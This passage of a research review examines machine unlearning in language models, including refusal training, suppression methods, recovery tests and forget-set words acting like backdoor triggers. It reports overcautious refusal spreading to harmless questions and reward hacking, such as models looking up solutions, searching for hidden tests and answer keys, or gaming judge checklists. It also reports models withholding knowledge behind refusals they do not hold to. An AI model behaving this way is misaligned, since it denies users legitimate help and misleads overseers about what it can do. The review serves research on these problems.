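The toy case has the same structure when the developer gives leaks too much weight, but its failure is harder to notice. An idle agent earns nothing for its task, which its designer sees immediately. A model that refuses every neighbour question can keep almost all its marks on a general exam, so its developer may have no reason to suspect a problem and lower the weight on leaks.

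The closest precedent is an early chat assistant that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2022 on human judgements of which replies were more helpful and which were more harmful. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, they reported that this assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced the problem to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

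Their new method had a model criticise and revise its own replies according to written principles, then used a model's judgements of harmlessness instead of the crowdworkers'. They wanted an assistant that explained its objections rather than dodging the question. OpenAI made a related change in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), shifting the focus of training from whether a request deserved a refusal to whether the reply was safe and helpful.

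The raters had asked for evasive replies to harmful requests, so the spread of those replies to later, harmless questions looks like over-generalisation. The assistant had also been trained to be helpful, which suggests that general helpfulness training does not reliably confine refusals to harmful requests. The comparison with forgetting is limited, because the harm in a request often depends on a purpose the user has not stated, whereas a question about a person the model was trained to forget usually contains that person's name.

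### The current picture of reward hacking

Recent cases of specification gaming mostly involve models doing too much. Rogero cites an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts at coding tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that the model had looked up 63% of its successful solutions instead of working them out. Other agents have searched for hidden tests and answer keys, and in one case attacked outside computer systems. None of the review's examples involves a model refusing too much.

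One of them does resemble spreading refusals. OpenAI had used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained later models on some of the resulting text, and several versions kept mentioning goblins. This didn't require intent from anyone, including the models. Rogero makes the same point about simple early systems, which found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. A small model can likewise game a word ban without any concept of a reward.

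*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why a word ban produces silence when so many other rewards produce excess. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a judge model to score each reply against a checklist and three stronger models to check the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical checklist items that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

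A better judge only partly solved the problem. When the three models compared medical replies using the checklist, they rated the trained model's reply higher on 85.8% of questions, but without the checklist they rated the original model's reply higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

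Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the checklists' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were correct or that something unwanted was absent. With training, replies grew longer and contained more false claims, though the researchers caution that this evidence is correlational.

The banned-word reward does the opposite, counting only what is absent from an answer. Plausibly, optimisation tends to produce excess when a reward counts only what is present, and silence when it counts only what is absent. The comparison also suggests that a more accurate leak detector would not fix broad refusal, because the reward would still give no credit for answering neighbour questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the corresponding approach to checklists, repairing their defects before training begins.

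*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of hacking. Tracking questions on neighbouring topics in the same way would show when refusals begin, but not whether the model is gaming the reward or refusal is spreading from the target topic, because reward can rise as refusals increase in either case.

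In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge and watch when the model begins to exploit it. A similar experiment for unlearning could include the same neighbour questions in two runs, with a small bonus for refusing them in only one. Refusals that appear in both runs would be spread, and the additional refusals in the run with the bonus would be gaming.

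### Would more varied training make refusals broader?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Its summary covers misaligned traits but not refusal, so applying the framework to broad refusal is an extrapolation.

The main worry in this line of work is *reward-seeking*, where a model reasons about what will score well instead of just doing the task. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is rare at the start. The evidence from real models is mixed. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the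 effect on the open model Olmo 3.

Varied training could favour refusal in the same way, even if the model doesn't reason about rewards. A trick for avoiding Marx's banned phrases is useless for Bruce Lee, but "I can't discuss that" works for both, so training one model to forget many people might strengthen a general habit of refusing more than training a separate model for each person. Balbastre and colleagues trained separate models. Variety should have the opposite effect if it includes neighbour questions that the model is rewarded for answering, because refusing everything would then stop working across the mixture. Researchers could test both predictions by training one model on all ten of Balbastre's people with these questions and another without them, then asking each model about an eleventh person.

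## How brittle the refusals are

A refusal can fail in two ways. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about Stephen King may still retain the fact and give it when asked in a different way. The model may also refuse a harmless question because it contains a word from the forget set. These failures need different remedies, and fixing one can make the other worse.

### Refusing while the knowledge remains

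*Unlearners Can Lie* tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, including Yuan and colleagues' "I don't know" training with answer preservation. This training only lowered Llama-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 71.09% to 70.70%. Successful forgetting would have brought it close to 25%. The multiple-choice test doesn't let the model refuse, but on open questions the training raised the refusal rate from 5.92% to 15.01%. The training had changed some of the model's replies but hardly affected which answers it could recognise. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that such training barely lowers the probability of the old answers.

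The Llama result is a weak example of knowledge hidden behind refusals, because the model still tried to answer about 85% of the open questions. Zephyr-7B is a clearer example, because it refused relatively often after the same training but kept high multiple-choice accuracy.

To test whether refusals last, the researchers followed each one by asking the model whether it was sure that it didn't know. They counted the refusal as consistent if the model said yes or refused again. Multiplying the refusal rate by the share of refusals that were consistent gives the share of questions on which the model held its position for two rounds. For Llama, consistency fell from 94.12% before training to 35.46% after it. The two-round rate was about 5.6% before training and 5.3% after it, so the increase in refusals disappeared after a single follow-up question.

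Consistency can drop without the model revealing the forgotten fact, because the follow-up allows only a yes or a no and doesn't ask for the fact again. "No" is also an ambiguous reply to a question about being sure of *not* knowing. In addition, the refusals in the training data mostly said that the model could not discuss biological weapons. A model that learned to decline on those grounds and then admits that it knows the answer is hardly lying, and is much less open to the charge of dishonesty than one that falsely says "I don't know".

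The next table shows results for Zephyr. RMU is the suppression-based method that redirects the model's internal activations. The last column counts right answers on a large set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Refused, first round (%) | Refused, both rounds (%) | General questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 1,597 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 1,512 |
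| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 1,592 |

In the third row, RMU suppressed the hazardous knowledge before refusal training began, but the model still lost more than half of its refusals. An unstable refusal is therefore not good evidence that the model has kept the knowledge.

ReVa, the paper's own method, moves the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards its state when it is about to decline an unanswerable question, instead of training on written refusals. This made the refusals more stable, but the refusal rate still fell from 64.0% to 25.5% over five rounds of reworded follow-ups.

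ReVa also provides some evidence on whether refusals spread to harmless requests. *Beyond Forgetting* found that unlearning along a refusal vector made a model refuse many harmless instructions, whereas ReVa did not reduce the model's accuracy on general questions. But most of those questions are far from hazardous biology, and none of the ReVa paper's utility tests covers ordinary virology separately.

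### Suppression has its own brittle results

Methods that never train on refusals can also appear to produce them. In another test, *Unlearners Can Lie* added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. A Llama model trained with NPO chose it 71.01% of the time, which looks like an admission of ignorance. But when an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California replaced that option, the model chose it 71.12% of the time. In a separate test with the options shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" on 19.24% of questions, about the rate expected from random guessing, because it had learned to avoid the first four positions.

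The Zephyr model trained with NPO was damaged more than any of the models trained to refuse. It answered only 53 general questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning. RMU didn't cause this damage, but the RMU model rarely admitted that it didn't know something. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, it made up a description. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) explains why. RMU pushes the representation of forget-set text towards a random vector, which makes the scores for the next word more random and lowers the model's confidence, so the model gives a wrong or nonsensical answer.

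### Training the two parts separately

If refusal training hides knowledge and suppression leads models to make up answers, a developer could combine the two. Chen and colleagues do this in Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, a method for models that take both images and text. In their benchmark, models learn about fictional people, each with a photograph and a biography, and then have to forget them.

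The suppression part applies the NPO loss only to the words that state the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of the name and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The refusal part uses a frozen copy of the model that is told it has no information about this person. The model in training writes its own replies and learns to match the copy's probabilities for each next word. The copy tends to complete a name that should be forgotten once the reply contains its beginning, so the researchers set the probability of those words to zero. A third part preserves answers about the people the model should remember.

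On Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell from 49.17% to 1.67%, while accuracy on the remaining people rose from 42.20% to 43.97%. The test was an ordinary multiple-choice one in which the model could refuse, and a refusal counted as wrong. A model that had lost the knowledge and guessed would score about 25%, so the 1.67% score mostly reflects refusals.

Chen and colleagues ran a stricter, *forced-choice* test only on the 8-billion-parameter version. It takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so the model can't avoid answering by refusing. The next table gives percentages for that model, for two controls that make it refuse without changing its weights, and for versions of the method with one part missing.

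| Version | Ordinary test, forgotten people | Forced choice, forgotten people | Accuracy, remaining people | Refusals, remaining people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.67 | 64.17 | 59.79 | – |
| Instructed to say "I don't know" | 0.00 | 43.33 | – | – |
| Pushed along a refusal direction | 0.00 | 45.83 | – | – |
| Full method | 5.00 | 15.83 | 62.33 | 1.16 |
| No suppression part | 42.50 | 50.00 | 49.18 | 0.53 |
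| No refusal part | 53.33 | 58.33 | 60.17 | 0.00 |
| No retain part | 3.33 | 8.33 | 2.24 | 100.00 |

The last row is one of the clearest published cases of the broad refusal shortcut. Without the retain part, the model refused every question about the people it should have remembered. Of the trained versions, it also had the lowest accuracy on the forgotten people in both tests, so a developer who looked only at forgetting would have picked it. When the same method included the retain part, with four retain examples for every forget example, the model refused only 1.16% of the questions about people it should have remembered.

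In the other rows, suppression without the refusal part lowered forced-choice accuracy by only six points, and the refusal part without suppression lowered it by 14. The two together lowered it by 48. Each part evidently depends on the other, which makes it harder to say that one removes knowledge while the other teaches the model how to refuse. The paper does not explain why they depend on each other.

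### Is the knowledge gone?

A forced-choice score below 25% can be a sign that the model still knows the answers. If a model always ranked the right answer last, anyone who noticed could find it by picking the last option. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and check where the right answer ranks on 120 questions about the forgotten people. Before unlearning, it ranked first on 77 questions, second on 31, third on 11 and last on one. After unlearning, the counts were 19, 36, 36 and 29, compared with 30 each for an even spread.

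The model therefore does not tend to rank the right answer last. But it ranks it first only 19 times, and a model with no information would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so some learned avoidance of the right answer probably remains. The paper tests all four counts together, which is less sensitive to a shortfall in one of them, and gets a p-value of 0.09. This avoidance has little practical value. Always taking the second-ranked option would give 30% accuracy, and with each answer moved through all four positions, accuracy averaged 27.71%, down from 56.04% before unlearning.

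This is good evidence that the training removed the preference for the right answer on these questions, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge was erased. In the controls, an instruction to say "I don't know" lowered forced-choice accuracy from 64.17% to 43.33% without changing the model's weights, so a low score can understate what a model knows.

The more serious reason is that some of the knowledge came back when the input changed in an ordinary way. The benchmark includes a second set of questions about the forgotten people, with reworded text and altered photographs. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 40.00% of these correctly, compared with 60.83% before unlearning. It answered only 3.89% correctly when the text was reworded but the photographs were the originals, so the altered photographs probably made the difference. The model seems to have learned to withhold facts when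 it sees particular pictures. On the second set, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 7.50% and a LLaVA model scored 35.83%.

Because the people are invented, the researchers could also have trained a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. That model would be a better standard than chance, since photographs give clues about a person and it might score above 25% by using them.

### When a test teaches the answer

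Much of the case against unlearning comes from more aggressive *recovery tests*, which try to bring forgotten knowledge back. Some train the model a little further, and others search for added text that makes it answer. Accuracy often returns almost to its original level, and researchers commonly conclude that the model never lost the knowledge.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, reply that some of these tests put information into the model. Their best evidence uses Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known about TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose substantially, even though learning about one invented author should not help with questions about another, so the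 questions must contain patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model that improves after similar training may also have learned these patterns, without recovering any of the forgotten information.

Feng and colleagues' argument about added text is weaker. They calculate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the right answers to 55% of a 1,300-question test. But earlier researchers had optimised such strings on fewer than ten questions, and a string cannot contain the answers to questions the researchers hadn't used to make it. To support their argument, Feng and colleagues made a string using a model that had memorised the whole test, then gave it to a model that had not. The second model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied answers, but it may also have helped the model use knowledge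 it already had.

The format of the test can matter as much as any added information. With one kind of added text, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared answer letters and 26.3% when they judged what it wrote. The format also changed how the methods ranked. On one measure, RMU and NPO both seemed to reduce memorisation when the model had to choose an option, but NPO tended to increase it when the model had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can overstate or understate forgetting. They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test adds, and test the formats that users will meet. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

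The objection about added information does not apply to the main results above. The Llama model kept its 70.70% without further training or a special prompt, and the altered photographs added no facts about the people in them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes studies in which unlearning in one language failed to carry over to others, and a translated question contains no more of the answer than the original.

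The objection about format applies, because an accuracy of 70.70% shows only that the model can pick the right letter, which is easier than stating the fact unprompted. The result is still a failure if the developer promised to delete the knowledge, but perhaps not if the aim was only to withhold it.

### Forget-set words as triggers

The opposite failure occurs on questions unrelated to the forgotten topic. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget WMDP's hazardous biology and computer security. They then replaced one wrong option in each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes Covid-19, a frequent term in the forget set. One of these questions was about the effects of compressing the facial nerve. As expected, the change made the questions slightly easier for the original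 model, because the right answer was still there and the new option was absurd.

The table gives MMLU accuracy for Zephyr-7B. Of these methods, only DPO trains on refusals. "MSE" and "KL" are retain losses that keep the model close to the original. The last column is for models trained with added noise, which is explained below.

| Method | Ordinary questions | With the forget-set term | With the term, after noise training |
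|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| DPO, KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO, KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |

A single irrelevant term reduced the first DPO model's accuracy to the level of guessing. The relative fall averaged about 45% for the two DPO models and about 43% for four models trained with NPO or its variant SimNPO, so refusal training is not the main cause. The average fall was smaller, about 23%, for RMU and two similar methods. The choice of retain loss had a large effect, but in opposite directions for DPO and NPO.

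Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a *backdoor attack*, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Unlearning has a similar effect without anyone planting a trigger, because training links everything in the forget-set text to the new behaviour, including words that also occur in harmless questions. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the damage can spread further when a forget request contains many common words.

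This kind of damage depends more on the words in a question than on its subject. A developer who checks only neighbouring topics would miss it, and the failure of unlearned models to find a repeated letter in "Challenger" also suggests this. But models can't refuse on the MMLU test, so it shows only that the term disrupts the choice of answer. Asking the same questions in conversation would show whether the DPO models say "I don't know" and the NPO models make something up.

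### Adding noise, and what it costs

To make models less sensitive to such words, Dang and colleagues add small random noise to the original model's internal representation of each retain example at one layer. They then use the noisy representation as the target for the retain loss. On average, this recovered about 66% of the lost accuracy for RMU and similar methods and 52% for the DPO and NPO family. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Too much noise made the results worse.

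They also derive an approximate probability that a forget-set word which increases the ordinary unlearned model's loss does not increase the noise-trained model's loss:

P ≈ ½ − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + ‖g′‖/‖g‖)]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance the word causes inside the model, and ν is the variance of the added noise. The gradients g and g′ measure how sensitive the loss is to the internal representation, without and with the word. More noise raises P, but never above one half. If η equals ν and the gradients are equally large, P is about 0.35. This formula does not support the paper's claim that the protection holds "with high probability". The measured accuracies are much better evidence that the method works.

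Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, shows why developers have to check for both kinds of failure. With NPO and the MSE loss, it raised accuracy on the altered questions from 43.2% to 58.7%, almost back to the original level. But the trigger had disappeared because the model had forgotten almost nothing. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions was 51.9%, compared with 54.4% before unlearning.

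Training with noise avoids that outcome but makes the forgetting easier to reverse. When Dang and colleagues later retrained the models on some of the forgotten material, those trained with noise regained the knowledge faster than the others. Both groups received the same material, so the information it added cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that noise smooths the model's response to small changes, which protects harmless questions but also lets the model relearn from fewer examples.
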